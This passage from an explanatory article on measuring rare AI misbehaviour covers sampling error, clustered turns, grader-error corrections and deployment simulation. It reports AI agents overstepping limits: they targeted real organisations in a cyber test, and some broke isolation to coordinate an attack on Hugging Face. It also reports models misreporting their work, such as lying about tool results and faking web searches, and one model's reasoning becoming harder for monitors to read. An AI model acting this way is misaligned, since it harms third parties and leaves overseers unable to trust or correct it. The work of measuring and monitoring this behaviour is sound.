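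A rate based on only a few cases is still very uncertain. The extremism rate in ChatGPT traffic rose from 0.8 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4, the largest relative increase among the disallowed-content categories for that release. But Williams and colleagues had only about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2, so the 0.8 represents about two flagged replies. The rise is probably real, since GPT-5.4's rate would have produced about nine in a sample that size, but the 5.6-fold estimate of its size is imprecise. The error bars in the paper's charts don't show this uncertainty well because they cover one standard error, which would contain the true rate only about two-thirds of the time even if the normal approximation held.

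### How common an unnoticed behaviour could be

So far the company has known what it was looking for, but a new model may also misbehave in ways that nobody has named yet. Williams and colleagues ran an automated audit for such behaviour. Before looking at the GPT-5.4 traffic, they preregistered a claim about it, filing the claim and the method of testing it with a public registry. They predicted that no new type of misbehaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above a certain rate, the *detection threshold*, which they derived as follows.

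Take one new type that occurs at rate $\theta$. In $N$ sampled turns it will turn up $K$ times, and the chance of fewer than ten occurrences is

$$\Pr[K<10]=\sum_{k=0}^{9}\binom Nk\theta^k(1-\theta)^{N-k}.$$

They assumed that the audit finds every type that occurs at least ten times and that there are at most ten new types. They allowed a 5% chance of missing at least one of them. That chance is never more than the sum of the chances of missing each type, so it is enough to keep each type's chance of being missed at or below 5% ÷ 10, or 0.5%.

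It remains to find the $\theta$ at which $\Pr[K<10]$ is 0.5%. The answer is the rate at which the type would occur about 20 times in the sample on average. With about 700,000 samples,

$$\theta=\frac{20}{700{,}000}\approx 2.86\text{ per }100{,}000.$$

On a service with a billion turns a month, a new kind of misbehaviour could therefore occur 28,000 times a month and still fall below the threshold.

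The threshold is high mostly because the audit needs ten occurrences to recognise a new type. It would fall to 0.76 per 100,000 if one example were enough, and rise to 10 per 100,000 if the audit needed 50. The number of types matters far less, since allowing for 100 of them instead of ten would raise the threshold only to 3.4 per 100,000.

The audit of GPT-5.4's traffic found no new type, which fits the prediction. But the prediction depends heavily on the assumption that the audit finds everything that occurs ten times, and there is little evidence for that assumption. The main evidence is a retrospective analysis, which concluded that the audit would have found *calculator hacking* before release. In this behaviour, GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it concerns one fairly common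 behaviour.

A larger sample would help if the audit misses a type of behaviour because it has too few examples, but not if the auditing model classifies the behaviour as normal or the behaviour leaves no trace in the text the model reads. Suppose that reasons like these give the audit a 20% chance of missing any given type, however often it occurs. Then no threshold on the rate of occurrence can bring the chance of missing a new type down to 5%. If such an audit finds no new types, that is evidence only against common types that it was able to recognise.

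### Turns from the same conversation

All these formulas treat turns as independent, but turns in the same conversation aren't. If a user is asking for violent content and the model has just supplied some, the next reply is far more likely to be bad than a random reply from the whole service.

Suppose that a sample contains $m$ turns from each conversation, that each turn's label has variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two labels from the same conversation have correlation $r$. The number of bad turns in one conversation then has variance

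$$m\sigma^2+m(m-1)r\sigma^2=m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)r].$$

The first term is what independent turns would give. The second comes from the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of turns. The factor in brackets is the design effect from clustering. (For the unequal weights of the previous section, the design effect had a different formula. If a sample has both problems, the two design effects roughly multiply.)

In the invented example, $m$ is 5. If $r$ is 0.25, the design effect is $1+4\times0.25=2$, so the variance doubles and the 200,000 turns give only as much precision as 100,000 independent ones. The interval widens by a factor of $\sqrt2$, from 49–71 to 45–75 flags per 100,000.

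For rare behaviour, $r$ is almost exactly the chance that any given other turn in a conversation is bad when one turn is. If $r$ is 0.25, each flagged turn has on average one other flagged turn in its conversation, as when the 120 flags fall in 60 conversations with two flags each. If the flags fall in 24 conversations where all five replies are bad, $r$ is close to 1, the design effect is 5, and the interval runs from 36 to 84.

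Real conversations vary in length, so the formula needs an average length that counts each conversation once for every turn it contains. In the earlier example, nine conversations in ten had two turns and the tenth had 50. The ordinary average is 6.8 turns, which with $r=0.25$ would give a design effect of 2.5. The weighted average is 37 turns, which gives the correct design effect of about 10.

A company can avoid most of this problem by grading one turn from each of many conversations. Williams and colleagues sampled individual turns from a very large pool and graded only the final reply in each, so their samples would rarely include two turns from the same conversation. The invented service could likewise draw its 200,000 turns from 200,000 conversations, but the grader would then have to read five times as many conversations to label the same number of replies.

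Clustering matters even more when the sample contains no cases. If turns are independent, zero flags in 200,000 turns would mean a rate of at most 1.5 per 100,000, or 15,000 turns a month. If the behaviour tends to affect whole conversations, the sample amounts to 40,000 independent observations and the bound rises to 7.5 per 100,000, or 75,000 turns a month. A sample without cases contains no information about how cases cluster, so we can't tell from the data which bound is right.

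### Measuring the correlation

When there are enough cases, nobody has to guess $r$. A formula that Miller proposed for model evaluations in 2024, which Bowyer and colleagues reproduce, estimates the clustered standard error directly:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2=\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac1{N^2}\sum_c\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}(y_{i,c}-\bar y)(y_{j,c}-\bar y).$$

Here $y_{i,c}$ is the label of turn $i$ in conversation $c$, $\bar y$ is the overall share of bad turns, and SE is the ordinary standard error. When the behaviour is rare, only pairs in which both turns are bad contribute much to the sum, so one can estimate it by counting those pairs. In the version of the invented example with 60 conversations of two flags each, there are 60 such pairs. Each counts in both orders, so together they add 120 to an ordinary variance of 120 (in squared flags), which again gives a design effect of 2.

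An alternative is a mixed-effects model, which assumes each cluster has its own random tendency to go wrong. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that a simple version uses a single figure for how much clusters vary, whereas Miller's formula takes the variation from the data. The formula therefore suits chat traffic better, since some conversations consist of near-identical requests and others move between topics.

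Clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as ordinary ones when an evaluation asks the same questions repeatedly, according to *evalci* (2026), which cites Miller. That means the design effect, which is the ratio of the two variances, is above 9.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the textbook design effect on real evaluation results. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems with many variants of each template. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a small maths model's score varied between samples with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, because a model that solves one variant usually solves the others ($r$ was about 0.74). The ordinary 95% interval stayed about as wide as before, so it contained the true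 score only 51% of the time. Multiplying its width by the square root of the design effect, with $r$ taken from a pilot on other questions, raised coverage to between 93% and 98% in the clustered samples.

The other main test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Tasks from the same repository were only weakly correlated, with $r$ around 0.03 to 0.04. But drawing 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks picked at random, because the effect of $r$ grows with the number of tasks from each cluster, here 20. The correlation also varied about tenfold between the AI systems tested. A value of $r$ measured on last year's model, or for a different behaviour, would be only a rough guide.

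Qiu's correction failed for one type of score, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. The correction may also be unreliable when a company estimates the chance of at least one failure over many turns, although solving maths problems is very different from rare misbehaviour.

All methods that estimate clustering from the sample need a fair number of clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a common minimum of about 50, and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. Qiu also resampled whole repositories to estimate how much the score would vary. With two repositories, the intervals contained the true value 53% of the time. With one, they never did, because a sample from a single repository contains no information about how much repositories differ.

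In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Miller's formula also gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model with clustering built in had the right coverage, but it had an advantage because the simulated data came from that same model.

The invented service can have this problem even with 40,000 conversations. If all its flags come from 24 of them, those 24 almost entirely determine the variance, and the estimate of the design effect is much less reliable than you would expect from so many conversations.

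### Agents that influence one another

Clusters of turns within a conversation are easy to identify. But AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and can use shared computer systems, may form clusters that nobody planned. Two investigations published in August 2026 describe such cases.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, spread over 10 runs, in which agents went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

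The 19 actions in 122 runs amount to 16 per 100 runs, but a run that produced one action often produced more, so the actions are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. It is better to count the runs that produced at least one action. These were 8% of all runs, with an exact confidence interval from 4% to 15%. That interval is still too narrow, because the runs weren't independent either. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. Some runs also shared a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution. AISI writes that the cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent.

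The average over the seven models also does not describe any one of them. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) contained such actions, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had none in 44 runs, but by the rule of three their rate as a group could still be almost 7%. AISI had also given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

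In the other case, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a set of cybersecurity tests in July 2026, intending to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined one attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

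No per-agent rate describes what happened, whatever the denominator. Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives a participation rate of 58%. Dividing 700 by all the agents that OpenAI launched would give 3.5% if there were 20,000 and 1.4% if there were 50,000.

If the 3.5% were each agent's independent chance of attacking, a test of 20 isolated agents would have a 51% chance of containing at least one attacker. But isolated agents can't join a joint attack, so good behavior by all 20 wouldn't show that a larger deployment was safe. If agents acted independently in a second launch of 20,000, we would expect between about 650 and 750 attackers. The actual number could easily be zero if no agent discovers how to send messages, or several thousand if more of them do.

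The design effect leads to the same conclusion. When all the agents belong to one cluster, $m$ is the number of agents, and their effective number, $m/[1+(m-1)r]$, cannot exceed $1/r$. With a correlation of $r = 0.5$, chosen for illustration, 1,200 agents provide about as much information as two independent observations. Launching more agents would hardly raise the effective number and might make the attack worse. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

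The unit to count is therefore the whole group of agents that can affect one another. Here there was one group and one attack. The exact 95% interval for one event in one trial runs from 2.5% to 100%, and even that is narrower than the data justify, since investigators examined this group because it had attacked someone. To estimate how often such attacks happen, OpenAI would have to count all the comparable groups it has launched, including those that attacked no one.

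## Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The interval of 49 to 71 per 100,000 turns describes how often the grader flags a turn. The behaviour may be rarer or more common, because the grader flags some harmless turns and misses some real cases. A larger sample doesn't fix this, since the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on the additional turns. To correct for them, the company needs *gold labels* (labels from trusted human reviewers), and many of them when the behaviour is rare.

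### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let $\theta$ be the true rate, $r$ the grader's recall (the share of true cases it flags) and $f$ its false-positive rate (the share of harmless turns it flags). True cases make up a share $\theta$ of all turns and harmless turns make up the rest, so the measured rate is

$$p=r\theta+f(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta=\frac{p-f}{r-f}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose the invented service's grader has a false-positive rate of 20 per 100,000 and a recall of 80%. The measured rate of 60 per 100,000 becomes (60 − 20) ÷ 0.8, or 50 per 100,000. That is 100 true cases in the sample of 200,000 turns. The grader flagged 80 of them, along with 40 harmless turns.

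The two kinds of mistake partly offset each other here, but how well they do so depends on the true rate. For the same grader:

| True rate, per 100,000 | Measured rate, per 100,000 | Measured ÷ true |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 820 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 28 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 21 | 21 |

False positives also make progress look smaller than it is. If the true rate halved from 50 to 25 per 100,000, the measured rate would fall only from 60 to 40.

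Dividing the error by the true rate shows why false positives dominate when a behaviour is rare:

$$\frac{p-\theta}{\theta}=\frac f\theta-(1-r+f).$$

Poor recall can lower the measured rate by at most 100%, but false positives raise it by about $f/\theta$, where $f$ is the false-positive rate and $\theta$ is the true rate of the behaviour. For a fixed $f$, this ratio grows without limit as the behaviour gets rarer. Dobi and colleagues give an example from their work on Pinterest. Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating content, and the grader has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Out of 100,000 views, 100 are violations, and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags about 100 of the other 99,900, so the measured rate is about 190 per 100,000, which is 90% above the true rate.

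OpenAI makes the same point with the example of a rare disease. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimates that the same share of ChatGPT messages, one in 10,000, shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce that figure even if no message showed such signs. OpenAI's post gives no error rates for its detector, so outsiders can't correct the estimate.

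Pinterest usually shows the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards. It applies the correction if the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or if the gap between automated and human labels gets close to the smallest change the company needs to detect. The invented grader meets the first condition, because its false-positive rate is a third of the measured rate. Since labelling errors tend to push rare rates upwards, Pinterest also checks sudden rises by having the model label the same items again and sending the most influential positives to policy experts.

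### How many gold labels it takes

The correction depends on accurate estimates of $f$ and $r$. One way to estimate $f$ is to collect 10,000 turns that reviewers have labelled harmless and count how many the grader flags. At a false-positive rate of 20 per 100,000, the grader would flag about two. The exact 95% interval for two in 10,000 runs from 2.4 to 72 per 100,000. Using the lower limit for $f$ gives a corrected rate of 72 per 100,000, while using the upper limit gives −15 per 100,000, which is impossible.

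Dobi and colleagues derive the variance of the corrected rate and find that, when violations are rare, most of it comes from uncertainty about $f$, so they first decide how many harmless items to validate. For the invented service, estimating the corrected rate to within 10 per 100,000 would take about 120,000 gold-labelled harmless turns, even if the recall and the measured rate were known exactly.

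Reviewing only the 120 flags takes much less work, and it is enough to measure the false positive rate because an unflagged turn can't be a false positive. If 80 flags are genuine, the other 40 are false positives among roughly 199,900 harmless turns, which gives a rate of 20 per 100,000 with an interval from 14 to 27. Precision is 67%, with an interval from 58% to 75%. The correction then reduces to the earlier formula for flagged traffic, which multiplies the measured rate by precision and divides by recall: 60 × 0.67 ÷ 0.8 = 50.

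Recall is much harder to estimate. About 20 of the 199,880 unflagged turns are missed cases, or one in 10,000. If reviewers read 10,000 of these turns at random, they will find one missed case on average and have a 37% chance of finding none. Even if they find one, the number of missed cases among all the unflagged turns could be anywhere from one to about 110. Recall could then be from 42% to 99%, and the true rate from 40 to 96 per 100,000. Reviewers can narrow these ranges by choosing turns with higher risk scores more often and weighting the results, but that won't help with cases the score also misses.

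A company could instead measure recall on a collection of known cases, but this would overestimate recall because a similar grader found many of those cases in the first place.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which statisticians introduced in 2023, doesn't estimate recall or the false-positive rate at all. Reviewers label a random part of the sample, and the company subtracts the grader's average error on that part from the measured rate:

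$$\hat\theta_{PPI}=\hat p-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat y_j-y_j).$$

Here $\hat y_j$ is the grader's label for turn $j$, $y_j$ is the gold label, and $m$ is the number of gold labels. A random sample of 10,000 turns from the invented service would contain about five true cases. The grader would flag four of them and two harmless turns, for a total of six. That is one too many, or an excess of 10 per 100,000, and subtracting it from the grader's rate of 60 gives 50. If the sample happened to contain one more case that the grader missed, the excess would be zero and the estimate would be 60.

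An improved version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the grader to adjust them:

$$\hat\theta_{PPI++}=\bar y+\lambda(\hat p-\hat p_{gold}),$$

where $\bar y$ is the share of gold-labelled turns that show the behaviour, $\hat p_{gold}$ is the share of the same turns that the grader flags, and $\hat p$ is the share it flags among the rest. If the gold-labelled turns happen to contain unusually few flags, the formula raises the estimate. The number $\lambda$ sets how far to trust the grader. A value of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a value of 0 ignores the grader. The best value for the invented service is about 0.63.

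*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for these methods. The table below applies them to the invented service, with 10,000 of the 200,000 turns gold-labelled at random. The last row, which doesn't come from the paper, shows the alternative of reviewing every flagged turn and 10,000 unflagged ones.

| Method | Standard error, per 100,000 |
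|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 22 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 22 |
| PPI | 18 |
| PPI++ | 16 |
| All 120 flags plus 10,000 unflagged turns | 11 |

When the true rate is 50 per 100,000, none of these methods gives a precise estimate. Rogan-Gladen hardly improves on ignoring the grader, even though the grader classifies 99.98% of harmless turns correctly. The last method does best because it treats flagged and unflagged turns as separate strata and labels every flagged turn, whereas a random set of 10,000 turns contains only about six flagged ones.

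Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI++ has a smaller variance than PPI, which has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen. They tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two AI models. They used about 10% of the votes as gold labels (41 to 49 per comparison) and built 90% intervals for how often people preferred one model. In some comparisons, intervals based only on the automated judge's labels never contained the true value. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were almost uninformative because they were 76 to 96 points wide.

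Those judges were poor, with $r-f$ between 0.14 and 0.46. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by $r-f$, so it multiplied errors by two to seven. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes in language models, had a similar problem in one of its tests. It estimated that EuroLLM 9B, a European model, gave authoritarian answers 52% of the time, with an interval from 33% to 100%.

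Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, are more favourable to Rogan-Gladen. Its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time in their simulations with 200 gold labels, and 95% to 99% of the time on Chatbot Arena. But on Chatbot Arena, the same number of human labels without any judge would have given a more precise estimate than the corrected version of any of the seven judges they tested. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the corrected judge was more precise than human labels alone.

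They also work out how to divide gold labels between true cases and harmless examples. In the notation used here, the best ratio of harmless examples to cases is approximately

$$\left(\frac1p-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-r}}.$$

For the invented service, that is 53 harmless turns per case, or about 185 cases in a set of 10,000. The whole sample of 200,000 turns contains only 100 cases, so the company would have to find the rest elsewhere.

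These results are of little use for behaviour as rare as 50 per 100,000, because the simulations by Chen and colleagues cover true rates from 10% to 90%, where random gold labels include plenty of cases. At low rates, the choice of method matters less than which items the company has its reviewers label.

### Using the same gold labels again

Gold labels are expensive, so a company will want to use them for more than one month. Suppose the true rate doubles from 50 to 100 per 100,000 while the grader's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. The measured rate rises to 100, and Rogan-Gladen correctly gives (100 − 20) ÷ 0.8 = 100. PPI with the old gold labels still subtracts 10 and gives 90. PPI++ gives an even worse estimate, about 75, because it partly relies on the old rate in those labels.

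Lee and colleagues also found in simulations that Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased when the gold-labelled set and the test set had different true rates, while PPI did not. This is Rogan-Gladen's main advantage, and it depends on the grader making mistakes at the same rates in both sets.

That assumption can fail badly when the model changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the uncorrected scores from two automated judges put it about 12 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using one set of gold labels for both models, increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other. The intervals for all of these estimates excluded zero, so a reader would have confidently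 concluded that Qwen was more accurate.

The judges could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but they were much better at judging Qwen's. Giving each model its own gold labels removed the false confidence, but the Rogan-Gladen intervals became too wide to be useful. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the gap at 13 to 15 points, and three of its four intervals missed the true difference. PPI++ can't avoid the problem by sharing labels either, because Fiedler shows that this is unbiased only when $\lambda=1/(r-f)$, which turns PPI++ into Rogan-Gladen.

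Fiedler recommends reporting $r-f$, known as Youden's J, for each model and checking whether it differs between models. Rogan-Gladen with shared labels can still mislead when this check finds no clear difference. On maths questions, the check found no clear difference in J and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind.

For rare behaviour, J is the wrong thing to check because it barely changes when the false-positive rate rises enough to distort the estimate. Suppose a new model writes in a style that raises the invented grader's false-positive rate from 20 to 40 per 100,000. The measured rate rises from 60 to 80 per 100,000, and correcting it with the old gold labels gives 75 instead of the true 50. J falls only from 0.7998 to 0.7996. A review of the new flags would catch the problem, since half of them would be false positives instead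 of a third.

### From an evaluation set to live traffic

A grader's error rates on an evaluation set may not apply to live traffic, even if the model stays the same. Test sets usually contain many borderline examples, because easy ones don't help distinguish good graders from bad ones.

Suppose the invented grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless turns that come close to breaking a rule, but only 0.01% of other harmless turns. If these borderline turns make up 0.5% of traffic, the overall false-positive rate is 20 per 100,000. The rate is about 1,000 per 100,000 in an evaluation set where half the harmless examples are borderline. Using the evaluation set's rate to correct a measured rate of 60 per 100,000 would give a large negative number.

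Pinterest's results suggest that a false-positive rate measured on a gold set can be higher than the rate on ordinary traffic. Dobi and colleagues report false-positive rates on two gold sets only as differences from a single human reviewer's rate. In one policy area, the best rate was 2.7 percentage points lower than the reviewer's, so the reviewer's must have been at least 2.7%. At that rate, ordinary traffic would produce 2,700 false flags per 100,000 items, which would make rare violations hard to measure. The gold set therefore probably contains many difficult items.

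The false-positive rate can also change while the model and the grader stay the same. If an election or a news story doubled the share of borderline turns to 1%, the invented grader's false-positive rate would rise to 30 per 100,000. The measured rate would rise to 70 and the rate corrected with old gold labels would rise to about 63, although the true rate would still be 50. Dobi and colleagues find that, on Pinterest, labelling quality and shifts in topic often cause more of the day-to-day variation than sampling error does.

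They draw the items for human checking at random from the same sample that produces the estimate, and give them the same weights. A mistake on a widely viewed item then counts for as many views as the item itself. A chat company can do the same, and can also check whether the error rate measured on an older set of gold labels still holds on live traffic. If the old rate was 20 false positives per 100,000, about 40 of the 120 flags should be wrong. If reviewers find that 75 are wrong, the old rate no longer applies.

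Estimating error rates separately for different kinds of turns also helps. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true rate together with the judge's recall and false-positive rate, and restricts those two to ranges that the gold labels support. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and dividing examples by how confident the judge was raised the gain to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few gold labels. But a range that excludes the real error rate biases the estimate, and the paper's analysis shows that when failures are rare, errors in the false-positive rate $f$ matter more than errors in recall. At a failure rate of 50 per 100,000, an error of 0.01 percentage points in $f$ affects the estimate about as much as an error of 20 percentage points in recall.

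### Graders that read the model's reasoning

Some behaviours are hard to recognise from a reply alone. Reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, helps a grader tell whether the model deliberately misled a user. This depends on the model continuing to write reasoning that reveals misbehaviour. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

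OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In the model card, it reported "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's reasoning compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Even when monitors could see the full context, the results were significantly worse than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

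Suppose the invented grader relies on reasoning and its recall falls from 80% to 50% with a new model. If the true rate stays at 50 per 100,000, the measured rate falls from 60 to 45. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old recall then gives an estimate of 31. The company would report that misbehaviour had fallen by more than a third, even though only the grader's recall had changed.

We don't know whether recall has fallen like this in ordinary use of Astra. OpenAI's system card says that Astra-class models could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions, but these findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to do so. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides its reasoning in apparently unrelated text. OpenAI's safety overview says that, judging by its alignment tests, Astra breaks security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. That may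 well be true, but a fall in the measured rate on live traffic would not be enough to confirm it, because lower recall would also reduce the measured rate.

New gold labels would help only if the reviewers have evidence that the grader lacks. If both rely on the same uninformative reasoning from the model, they will miss the same cases, and the grader's recall will look better than it is. For some behaviours, reviewers can check other evidence, such as the record of tool use when a model claims to have searched the web. Graders that look for violent or sexual content can mostly rely on the reply, and graders of public chat data often have no reasoning to read. The problem is worst for behaviours that depend on what the model was trying to do.

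### When the human reviewers disagree

So far we have assumed that the gold labels are correct, but experts disagree too. For its October 2025 post, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies in serious mental-health situations. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. If every reply had one right answer and the experts made independent mistakes, equally often in both directions, each expert would be right only about 82% to 87% of the time.

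These were difficult conversations, and reviewers would agree far more often about ordinary ones. But even occasional mistakes matter when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a reviewer reads 10,000 unflagged turns from the invented service, finds the one missed case and wrongly marks five harmless turns as cases. The company would conclude that the grader had missed 120 cases in the sample instead of 20, and its estimate would double to 100 per 100,000.

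Preventing this mistake takes little work, because a second and third reviewer need to check only the six turns the first marked. Pinterest validates its automated labels against a majority vote of three people. Dobi and colleagues found that, on Pinterest's gold sets, such a vote had recall about 3 points higher and a false-positive rate 1 to 2 points lower than a single reviewer.

A majority vote can correct careless mistakes but can't settle a disagreement about where to draw the line. Dobi and colleagues say their labeller's false positives are rarely harmless and typically borderline, and reasonable people are most likely to disagree about borderline material. When reviewers disagree in this way, a company can publish a range of rates. Suppose all three reviewers confirm 65 of the invented service's 120 flags, and at least one confirms 95. If recall is 80% under either standard, the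 true rate is 41 per 100,000 by the strict count and 59 by the lenient one. That range is almost as wide as the original sampling interval, and collecting more turns would not narrow it.

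## Forecasting a new model by replaying recent conversations

All the estimates so far describe a model that people already use. A company deciding whether to release a new model has no traffic from it to sample, and its hard test prompts give the wrong rate for ordinary use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI developed a method for this case called *deployment simulation*. It takes recent conversations with the current model, removes the last reply from each, has the new model write a replacement, and counts the bad replacements. They tested how well these counts predict what happens after release. Some forecasts were very good and others were badly wrong. On the main test, the method did no better than assuming the new model would behave like the old one.

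### From old conversations to a forecast

OpenAI samples user turns uniformly from recent traffic. For each one, it keeps the *prefix*, which is the conversation up to and including the user's message, and discards the rest. The new model then writes the next reply in an environment meant to resemble the live product.

An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on OpenAI's list, and OpenAI adds any important ones. OpenAI then freezes a grader prompt for each behaviour, and the share of new replies that the grader flags is the forecast rate for that behaviour. If OpenAI releases the model, it runs the same graders on the model's real traffic and compares the two rates. The graders have to stay the same because a stricter prompt after release would make the model look worse than forecast.

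Let $R(X\to Y)$ be the flagged rate when model $X$ answers prefixes from model $Y$'s traffic, and let $R(X)$ be the flagged rate in $X$'s own traffic after release. The forecast of $R(X)$ is $R(X\to Y)$.

The new model writes only one reply per prefix, so any earlier replies come from the old model. Suppose the old model agreed to a user's request for a graphically violent story, which the new model would have refused. When the fifth turn is replayed, the new model is continuing that story. Replaying the whole conversation would avoid this but would require a simulated user to react to the new replies. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

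The data were about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate or sexual content, and the other nine are mostly ways of misleading users, such as claiming to be working in the background. GPT-5 has no predecessor in the data, so the team could forecast three releases, which gives 60 pairs of forecast and outcome. The team fixed only the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

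### Two scores and three forecasts

The simpler of the paper's two scores is the *multiplicative error*, which is the larger of forecast divided by outcome and outcome divided by forecast. A forecast of 30 per 100,000 and a forecast of 120 are both wrong by a factor of 2 if the outcome is 60. (Williams and colleagues apply Jeffreys smoothing to the rates first.)

For their statistical tests they used the *binomial negative log-likelihood*, which measures how surprising the outcome is if the forecast is right. If the forecast rate is $p$ and graders flag $K$ of $N$ sampled turns, the score per turn is

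$$-\frac1N\left[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\right],$$

and lower is better. To compare two forecasts $p_1$ and $p_2$, one subtracts their scores. For rare behaviour $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so with $q=K/N$ for the outcome, the difference is

$$\Delta\approx(p_1-p_2)-q\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}.$$

If all three rates are per 100,000 turns, so is $\Delta$, and a negative value means that the first forecast was better.

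Three categories from the GPT-5.4 test show how this works. *Lying about tools* means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. *Fabricated facts* means presenting something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates it isn't. *Calculator hacking* is the fake web search described earlier. The rival forecast for each is the rate in GPT-5.2's real traffic. All rates are per 100,000 turns.

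| Behaviour | Simulation forecast | Outcome | Previous rate | Error of simulation | Error of previous rate | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 | 1.04 | 3.2 | −97 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 | +100 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 | 21 | 3.2 | +57 |

For lying about tools, $\Delta$ is 133.2 − 206.8 × 1.115, or about −97. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would triple, and it did. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth, and that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but it tripled.

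A company could tolerate the first kind of error in the table, where the old rate gives no sign of a rise, because everyone knows that the old rate contains no information about the new model. The simulation's errors are more dangerous because a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 looks like evidence that the problem has gone away.

Multiplicative error penalises a forecast that is off by a factor of 2 equally, whatever the behaviour's true rate, while log-likelihood penalises it in proportion to how common the behaviour is. Log-likelihood also penalises overestimates more than underestimates of the same factor. At a true rate of 60 per 100,000, forecasting 120 scores 18 points worse than a perfect forecast, but forecasting 30 scores only 12 points worse. For safety decisions, one would usually want underestimates to be penalised more.

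Both scores also compare one set of grader flags with another, so neither shows whether the flags are right. For example, the invented service's grader has a recall of 80% and produces 20 false positives per 100,000 harmless turns. If a simulation produces 5 truly bad replies per 100,000 and real use produces 20, the grader flags 24 replies in the simulation and 36 in real use. The forecast is wrong by a factor of 4 but appears to be wrong by a factor of 1.5.

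### The registered tests

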